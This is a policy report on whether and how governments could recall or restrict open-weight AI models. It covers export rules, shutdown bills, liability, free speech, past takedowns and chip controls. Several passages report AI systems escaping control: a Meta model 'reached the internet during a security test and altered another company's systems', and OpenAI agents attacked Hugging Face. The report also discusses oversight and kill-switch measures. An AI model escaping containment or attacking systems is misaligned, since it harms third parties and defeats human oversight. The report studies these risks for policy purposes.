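The Biden administration kept this distinction when it wrote the first export rule specifically for weights, in January 2025. The rule created a category, ECCN 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that because the rule excluded publicly released weights, it left most open development uncontrolled. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

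Officials could try to remove the exclusion, but licensing fits badly with open publication because an exporter has to know who is receiving the goods. An earlier Just Security article argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access without doing much about foreign risks. Khawam (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

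### Why SB 1047 covered only the developer's copies

California's SB 1047, which the legislature considered in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down fully. Open-source developers feared that they would have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

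Without that limit, the duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

The bill would separately have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the machines of any customer that rented enough compute to train such a model. This would have covered copies that other people ran on a large scale from published weights, but not a copy on a single server.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives the state no power to order a shutdown.

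### Repositories, cloud hosts and app stores

A repository such as Hugging Face can take down a model's official page and every copy it recognises. A cloud host can stop running the model for its customers, which matters more for a model as large as K3.

Copyright law gives hosts a strong reason to remove files when the owner complains, but it is little use against most open-weight models because their owners have given everyone permission to copy them. The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for official orders to remove illegal content, which might include a model that broke the AI Act. In the United States, the most promising existing power is the Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme, which covers products from foreign adversaries.

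Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to use ICTS against Chinese models. In June 2024, Commerce banned the antivirus software of one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. Commerce could ban Moonshot's models in the same way. In January 2025, it banned a category of connected-vehicle technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, and it could write a similar rule for models. Under either approach, Commerce could forbid American companies to host Chinese models or to pass requests to servers in China.

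ICTS applies only to foreign adversaries, so it could not remove an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo. ICTS also rests on an emergency-powers statute that bars the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials". Partly for that reason, two federal courts blocked the Commerce Department's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A host could argue that model weights are informational materials too, and no court has settled the question.

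In 2024, Congress got around the TikTok rulings by passing a statute that bars app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok, or any similar app the president designates. Violators face penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025. Lawmakers could write a comparable one for hosts of AI models.

An order to an app store can remove a developer's chat app from phones, but it can't remove the developer's model weights from computers. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face.

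### Business users and individual holders

Companies are fairly easy to reach because they have addresses, auditors and something to lose. If a national authority finds that a product is dangerous and breaches the AI Act, Article 79 lets the authority require the maker, the distributor or a business user to withdraw or recall the product within 15 working days. If Alder's hospital group were in Europe, a regulator could make the hospitals stop using a product built on the AI system, even if it could do nothing about other copies of that system.

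Governments can also stop buying AI systems. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests a slower route through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can publish testing standards but cannot make them binding. The institute's guidance on protecting sensitive government information started as advice and is now a condition in defence contracts. Standards for models could spread the same way, first among cloud companies and large customers, then through federal purchasing.

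The authorities can order an individual to delete a copy only if they know that person has one. The alternative is to make possession a crime. The British government proposed this in February 2025 for AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children, with a sentence of up to five years. Such a law gives police grounds to act on copies they come across and deters some people from keeping one. It is easiest to justify for a tool with no lawful purpose and harder for general models, because millions of people use them for ordinary work and many would not know that their software contained a banned one.

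In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) defends a ban on dangerous open-weight models despite these difficulties. Some offenders still get guns and child sexual abuse material where they are banned, but governments have not concluded that the bans are pointless. A banned model would survive mainly on the dark web, where ordinary companies would not go. MacCarthy thinks the real gap in enforcement is among hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperating with China to close it.

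This argument is convincing for ordinary companies, which make up most of the demand for large models. But MacCarthy goes too far in assuming that criminals would need Hugging Face or an American cloud company to get the weights. A banned model could spread from user to user, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. If a single user could cause a disaster with a model's capability, a ban that removed 99% of use might still fail.

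### The American dispute over Chinese models

The Trump administration considered at least four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a list of organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence.
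- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

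Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation blocked all four. Some of them, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House by the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the leading American models, and the idea of a ban quickly returned.

On 23 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, publicly accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese developers would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions,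 according to Lawfare.

Supporters of restrictions had both a commercial motive and evidence that the models were unsafe. The Commerce Department's testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with all their requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites both findings but still opposes a rushed ban, partly because it would look arbitrary without published tests.

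Uren opposes an outright ban for a more practical reason. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

An Entity List designation would probably have done less than its supporters hoped, because the list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. Axios' source said that a designation would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories without a licence. But after Commerce listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, the makers of the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf still built its models into their products. Financial sanctions could have more effect on K3, because if the Treasury blocked dealings with Moonshot, a large American host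 generally could not sign the agreement that K3's licence requires.

In August, the White House settled on a framework that excluded open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a voluntary arrangement in which companies submit closed models to the government before release. The framework's text says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for K3, and that officials were still negotiating separately over access to Chinese models and government purchasing.

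The exclusion gives developers an odd incentive to publish a model's weights, because doing so avoids review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy asks why that should spare it the same review. If anything, review is more necessary before a release that the developer cannot reverse.

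The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. At that point Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. By early December, no published federal rule appeared to forbid Americans from downloading or hosting Chinese weights. Procurement rules, the threat of listing and public pressure may still have deterred some companies. One of Axios' sources had predicted in July that these would have a more lasting effect than a formal ban.

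### Whether China has restricted the export of weights

China could end the supply of new Chinese models more easily than the United States could, because it has authority over the developers. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. As the models become better at hacking, the Chinese government may not want its companies handing them to everyone. By October, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was asking about the same possibility in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

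China could restrict exports of model weights by adding them to its existing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say in any sale of the app.

It does not seem to have imposed a general ban. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so either no such rule applied or the company had permission. Any future rule would stop only new releases.

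### Would liability make hosts stop?

Liability would make a host pay for harm caused by a model it ran. In theory, this is more flexible than a ban, because each host can decide whether a model is worth the risk. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, also argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the companies that provide access. These companies can see how customers use a model and can cut them off.

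Hosts currently pass much of the risk to their customers. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, the only time a major cloud company has publicly made such a claim about a Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety testing to the customer.

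Suppose a large host earns $5 million a year from a model and faces a 5% annual chance of a $200 million claim. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would drop the model. If $1 million a year of testing and monitoring cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $2 million, and the host would keep the model and pay for the precautions. Suppose a small host earns $1 million a year from the same model and has only $10 million in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500,000 a year, and it would keep the model without paying for the testing.

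These figures are invented, but the pattern is common wherever companies can go bankrupt. Liability would influence the large, careful hosts most, while some users would move to small or foreign ones. Requiring every host to carry insurance would reduce the problem within the country. Nobody seems to have measured how hosts of AI models respond to liability.

Victims would also have trouble proving their cases. If someone used K3 to break into a company, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, let alone which host ran it. The executive order considered in 2025 concerned breaches of the model's own security, such as a hidden back door that exposed the host's customers. It would not obviously have made a host pay when a customer used a working model to attack someone else.

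American law protects repositories more than cloud hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people upload, and a repository could argue that this covers model weights. A company that runs a model and sends back its answers has a weaker claim because it helps produce those answers. Congress could change the statute, but a president could not override it by executive order.

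### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission in advance. If weights are speech, a law that required a licence to publish them could count as prior restraint.

The best precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks, although researchers do study them and publish altered versions.

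Governments can still regulate code that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could use the same argument to defend a limit on models that break into computers.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to block a film and must carry the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. A licensing agency for models could follow the same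 procedure, though testing a model might take longer than watching a film.

The reason for a restriction would matter a great deal under the First Amendment. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing models for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as for security flaws. A ban based on what a model says about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square would target the opinions it expresses rather than a function such as hacking. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans who read or host Moonshot's models have First Amendment rights, though Moonshot itself, in China, may not.

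### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Several narrower bills deal directly with shutdowns or bans.

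| Proposal | Main power | Likely effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Outside verification; government may block dangerous models | No recall power in the published summaries |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before release | Approval comes too early to affect existing copies |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Binding safety standards; emergency orders to halt a model | Could stop the developer's service; effect on other people's copies unclear |
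| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Outlaws superintelligent AI | Could make continued use illegal if a published model met the definition |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Largest developers must be able to shut systems down | Developers cannot do this for copies they do not control |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version and lists safety reports, licensed outside verifiers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also alert officials to problems early. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of incident that developers would have to report, and three of them, including loss of control of a model, require no actual harm. Under California and New York law,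 by contrast, an incident generally involves death, injury or lost property, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence for each advanced release. This would be a strong control on American open-weight models, since a regulator could refuse a licence before any copies existed. Moonshot could still publish from China, and the Commerce Department would then need a separate power over American hosts.

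Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when the danger is serious and immediate. The release does not mention hosts or private copies. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that included copies run by strangers, few developers would dare to publish a powerful model.

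An older Senate bill, S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, explicitly covers open release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would prohibit any deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would test AI systems for abilities such as copying themselves and scheming. Like the MONITOR Act, the bill would apply before a system is published.

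The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could apply to existing copies because it would ban a kind of system, not just its release. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes a list of "precursor" traits that would also make a system illegal. If a court found those traits in a model like K3, running it could become an offence, but police would still have to find whoever was running it.

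Like SB 1047, the shutdown bills raise the question of which copies of a system a developer must be able to stop. The Office of Rep. Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act would guarantee that the largest developers can stop a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. If such a duty covered only the developer's own copies, as SB 1047's did, companies that can already switch off their own servers would have to do little more than make sure the procedure works.

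An emergency power also needs a clear trigger. California and members of Congress made several emergency-shutdown proposals in one week in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that lawmakers can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but someone must still decide what evidence justifies it and who gives the order, and test the procedure beforehand.

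Congress may not act soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, in September, senators of both parties expected none of the bills then before them to advance. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". If the SAFE AI Act passed, its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by a year at most, so within those 18 months developers could publish open-weight models stronger than any model on sale when the bill became law.

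## What happened when other services without a single owner were shut down?

Authorities have tried to shut down pirate websites, online drug markets, a network of hijacked computers and a cryptocurrency program. Each attempt reduced use of its target, but none ended the activity permanently. Drug sales took about nine weeks to recover, while use of the cryptocurrency program stayed low for well over a year.

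### Blocking pirate websites in Britain

Between 2012 and 2014, the High Court in London ordered Britain's six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block certain pirate sites. The order of April 2012 covered only the Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site in the country, with a reported 3.7 million users. The court added 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. These orders did not remove any films from the internet, and people could still reach a blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

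*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used a company's records of the websites thousands of British people visited in the months around each blocking order. It compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, since a block should affect heavy users most.

Visits to the Pirate Bay fell by 80% to 95% after it was blocked, depending on the group of users. But these people then used other torrent sites and VPNs more, with no lasting increase in their use of legal services such as Netflix. After the 19-site block, however, users of the blocked sites made about 8% more visits to paid streaming services than they otherwise would have, and after the 53-site block they made 7% to 12% more. They also made fewer visits to at least some of the pirate sites that were still open.

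Judging by the raw counts, Pirate Bay users do not seem to have replaced every visit they lost. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to the site and only 22 more to other torrent sites. But one visit can lead to several downloads, and people chosen for heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next anyway. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier report by three of the same researchers, describes the effect on total piracy as small.

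Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked better because they made substitutes harder to find. Someone who lost only the Pirate Bay probably knew another site already, but a person who lost 19 sites might have had to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk downloading malware.

In 2013, visits fell at open cyberlockers, which store whole files, but not at open torrent sites, which help users exchange pieces of files. If the larger blocks had worked by frightening people, visits to both should have fallen. Many people found cyberlocker files through sites that collected links to them, and the court had blocked some popular link sites.

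Earlier studies suggest that removing pirated files works better than removing links to them. When American authorities closed Megaupload in 2012, they took more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material offline, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. Kino.to, a popular German site, only linked to files stored elsewhere. After authorities closed it, new link sites appeared and legal viewing did not increase.

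The British results cover only the three months after each block, so users may have found new pirate sites later. The researchers' programme at Carnegie Mellon University receives donations from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, although the researchers say the association had no control over the work.

### Seizing online drug markets

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first of a new kind of online market that sold mainly illegal drugs. Buyers paid in bitcoin, and software called Tor hid where the users and servers were. American authorities closed it in October 2013. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled at one rival and more than quadrupled at another.

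In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries seized several markets at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) studied five of the largest markets: three that police had seized and two, Agora and Evolution, that were still running. They estimated sales from the number of reviews, since buyers usually leave one after each purchase.

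Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, and then climbed to roughly twice their pre-operation level. Prices hardly changed, probably because the surviving markets still offered plenty of drugs.

The operation seemed to affect dealers more than buyers. Of the dealers who had sold only on the seized markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. But the researchers could not recognise dealers who had adopted completely new names, or follow those who moved to smaller markets or back to the street. Buyers gave more of their business to fewer dealers, perhaps because they trusted those dealers more.

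These figures are approximate because the data often covered only part of a market. Sales were also growing quickly before the operation, so they might have risen even further without it.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* examined 39 markets and found that the number of dealers fell by 627 after Onymous, a police operation, and by 910 when the Evolution market closed in 2015. By then Evolution had about 72% of the reviews in Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's data. Its closure did more damage because Onymous had left much of the trade dependent on it.

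Police were still closing large markets a decade later. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* describes the June 2025 seizure of Archetyp, which had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings.

### Taking over the Emotet botnet

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The Emotet botnet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later rented out access to the infected machines to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware and steal data.

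According to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Emotet relied on several hundred servers around the world, and authorities from eight countries took control of this infrastructure in January 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police replaced the malware on some of the servers with their own file, expecting infected computers to download it during a routine update. The file cut each computer off from Emotet's operators. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, too many to visit individually.

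The file did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet. NetSec.news reports that police arrested two people and, in April, removed Emotet itself from the infected machines.

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that a gang running another botnet, TrickBot, was helping Emotet's operators infect new computers. The new network seemed fairly small at first, but CISO MAG reported that the number of its control servers had grown from 8 to 14 in a day.

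Police could disable so many copies of Emotet because its operators had built a way to control them all, and whoever held the servers had nearly exclusive control. Downloaded model weights don't come with a way to control every copy. Emotet was able to return after police had cleaned the infected machines because enough of the people who knew how to run the botnet were still free.

### Sanctions on software that nobody could change

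Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, where thousands of computers maintain a public record of cryptocurrency payments. Anyone can see which address paid which. To hide the link between two addresses, users deposit a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. The more people use a pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the pools.

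On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the software, and North Korean hackers were among its users. The software kept running, but the main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to it.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found that average weekly transactions fell by 72% after the sanctions. Weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307. This is a simple comparison of averages up to December 2023, so a general slump in cryptocurrency may explain some of the drop, although use fell sharply as soon as the Treasury acted. The money held in every pool except the largest eventually exceeded its earlier average, and this gave the remaining users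 some anonymity.

Tornado Cash also depended on builders, the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks. Twelve of them built 79% of all blocks. Several large builders continued to include Tornado Cash transactions until August 2023, when a federal court upheld the sanctions. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks were excluding Tornado Cash transactions. Titan, a company that built about 11% of blocks, then handled nearly all of those that large builders still included.

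Some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions even though blocks containing them earned lower fees. Brownworth and colleagues suggest that these builders had philosophical reasons and that others changed their practice once the law seemed clearer. Use of Tornado Cash later began to rise again, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024).

In November 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed the earlier ruling. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 emergency-powers law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Willett (2024) wrote for the court that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the pools, because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them.

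The Treasury replied that its rules also treated contracts and services as property. Willett held that the pools were neither, and that even if they were, they would have to be ownable to count as property. The sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The ruling did not protect the parts of Tornado Cash that somebody could still change, and Willett noted that Congress could update the law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

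This reasoning only partly applies to model weights. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer such as Moonshot can still attach a licence to them, so a court might find that it has a property interest. The ruling could matter for Chinese models because the Commerce Department's ICTS programme rests on the same 1977 law. A host might argue that the developer no longer has a property interest in copies that other people hold. Courts outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi would not have to follow the Fifth Circuit.

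### Why some shutdowns worked better than others

| Target | Where users could go | Who carried out the order | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Many familiar sites | Six internet providers | Users moved to other pirate sites |
| 19 pirate sites, then 53 more | Fewer familiar sites; legal streaming | The same six providers | More legal viewing for at least three months |
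| Drug markets, 2014 | Two large surviving markets | Police | Sales fell for nine weeks, then doubled |
| Emotet, 2021 | Other botnets | Police who seized its servers | Inactive for almost ten months |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | The same pools, less conveniently | Websites, exchanges and some builders | 72% fewer weekly transactions on average |

The British blocks give the best evidence on how much the number of substitutes matters, because the number of blocked sites changed while the country and the internet providers stayed the same. But blocking 53 more sites had about the same effect on legal viewing as blocking 19, so blocking more sites may achieve little once the best-known ones are blocked.

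Substitutes do less to offset a shutdown if switching to them takes effort. A drug buyer who lost Silk Road 2 could register on Evolution, which worked in much the same way. Tornado Cash users could keep using the same pools, but they lost the websites that made this easy.

A service is also easier to shut down when it depends on a small number of intermediaries, provided they comply. Six companies could block a site for nearly everyone in Britain. Ethereum's block builders were similarly concentrated, but several cooperated only after a court had ruled, and one large builder's refusal was enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions moving.

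The evidence on repeated enforcement comes mostly from copyright. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of a Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court. Music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement slackened. In another study, e-book sales rose by 15% for titles whose pirated copies a company searched for and had taken down and removed from search results. The police operations against drug markets in 2013 and 2014 were 13 months apart, which gave dealers and buyers plenty of time to regroup.

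### How far the comparison with AI goes

Model weights are as easy to copy as films, and many hosts can offer the same files. Removing a model from Hugging Face alone would probably resemble the Pirate Bay block, since many users already know another host. A government would do better to have the main download sites, catalogues and cloud companies remove the model and its best-known derivatives at the same time. Private copies would remain, but many casual users would probably give up.

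If an AI system were shut down, what its users did next would matter more than it did for film piracy. Film studios wanted pirates to switch to services like Netflix, but a person who switches to another AI model may get the same dangerous ability.

The people who keep using a service may be the ones the authorities most wanted to stop. After the Pirate Bay was blocked, its heaviest users nearly tripled their visits to VPN sites, though from a very low level. A 72% fall in piracy would satisfy a film studio, but the same fall in use of a dangerous model might leave its most harmful users in place.

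Ordering the main hosts of K3 to stop running it could reduce its use more than blocking websites reduces piracy. Almost any computer can play a film, but few people can run a model as large as K3 without a host.

AI models also go out of date faster than films or drugs. A nine-week interruption made little lasting difference to drug buyers, who wanted the same products afterwards. Most people who use an AI model will want a newer one within about a year. If a model's use fell for as long as Tornado Cash's did, many of its ordinary users would have switched to a newer one before it became easy to get again.

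## Can control of chips and data centres stop a model?

Governments that control advanced chips and large data centres could prevent or delay the training of future models. They could also stop hosts from running published models as large as Kimi K3 for the public, but could do little about small ones that run on ordinary computers. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, and Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all its foreign computing power.

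### Why training is easier to stop than use

Chip production is the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Barnett writes that only a handful of suppliers make the fast memory these chips need and the machines that print their circuits. The finished chips are concentrated too. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and China has about 15%.

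Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, while running it takes one small cluster. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and the government then closes the site, but the developer has hidden 1,000 of the chips. Repeating the training on those would take 25 years. But K3 runs on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1,000 H100s could run 31 copies of it. Controls that reach 99% of chips would therefore stop nearly all frontier training but still leave enough chips to run many copies of a finished model.

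### Barnett's plan for keeping restraint possible

Barnett asks how governments could later lose the ability to restrain AI, starting from a plan they might want to use. He does not argue that they must restrain it today.

Under this plan, governments would ban training runs that used more than a set amount of compute. They would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, check them for forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory to those sites. They would also restrict research on making training more efficient or spreading it across many sites, since either could let someone train a dangerous model without crossing the limit. Each country would let the others verify its compliance.

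People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider "catastrophically dangerous". He means models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or do either after someone modified them. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well. They could look for forbidden kinds of work or allow chips to run only approved models, but they would need to find every small cluster able to run the dangerous model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

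He lists, in four groups, 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware fails | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Training limits stop working | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Training spreads across small sites; research restrictions fail | |
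| Dangerous models exist | A developer trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics prevents action | | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

Some of these problems make others worse. Better algorithms, for example, matter more if governments have lost track of many chips, because more people can then use the algorithms in secret. The new methods in the table include letting a model work longer on each task, which can make it more capable without more training.

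Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return when it comes. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it. He therefore wants governments to take five steps early:

- Find existing stockpiles of chips, fight smuggling and require new chips to report their location.
- Keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
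- Pay for research on monitoring what chips are doing.
- Make developers report their models' abilities, serious incidents and hardware.
- Build enough trust between the United States and China for each to verify what the other is doing.

None of this would halt AI development or stop a dangerous model that people had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a published model that roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking. A government that judged such a model dangerous would have to attempt the harder task of controlling inference.

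### The available measures

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments could use. It rates a measure's readiness as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if the measure needs significant work, and low if it lacks a working prototype.

| Purpose | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
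| Locate chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres; monitor them continuously | Move chips into registered data centres | Location checks built into chips |
| Control manufacturing | Watch for new factories; shut factories down | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain the required controls |
| Control use of chips | Set compute limits; restrict or switch off chips at the data centre | Define dangerous abilities; decide which sites to monitor; build chips suited only to inference | Controls built into chips; monitoring software; limits on consumer hardware |
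| Watch developers | Require reports; test models; protect whistleblowers; spy | Inspect safety practices; place auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Limit the spread of models | Restrict access; restrict open release | Protect weights; protect research secrets | Models that run only on certain chips; models that resist dangerous retraining |
| Slow research | Track researchers; tell models not to help with AI research | Ban some kinds of research; monitor researchers' computers | |

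Most of these measures come too early to affect a published model. The main exceptions are switching off chips at the data centre, which governments could do now, and controls on chips or consumer hardware, which are the least developed.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, so rival countries could easily check that production had stopped. The researchers think a pause might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough, even without controls on existing chips. In 2025 they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so each year of waiting makes the pause less useful.

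### How a chip could show where it is

One way to locate a chip is to time its answers to a trusted computer. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a tamper-resistant part of the chip and records where the buyer intends to use it.
2. A trusted server near that place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which shows which chip has replied.
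4. The server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away.

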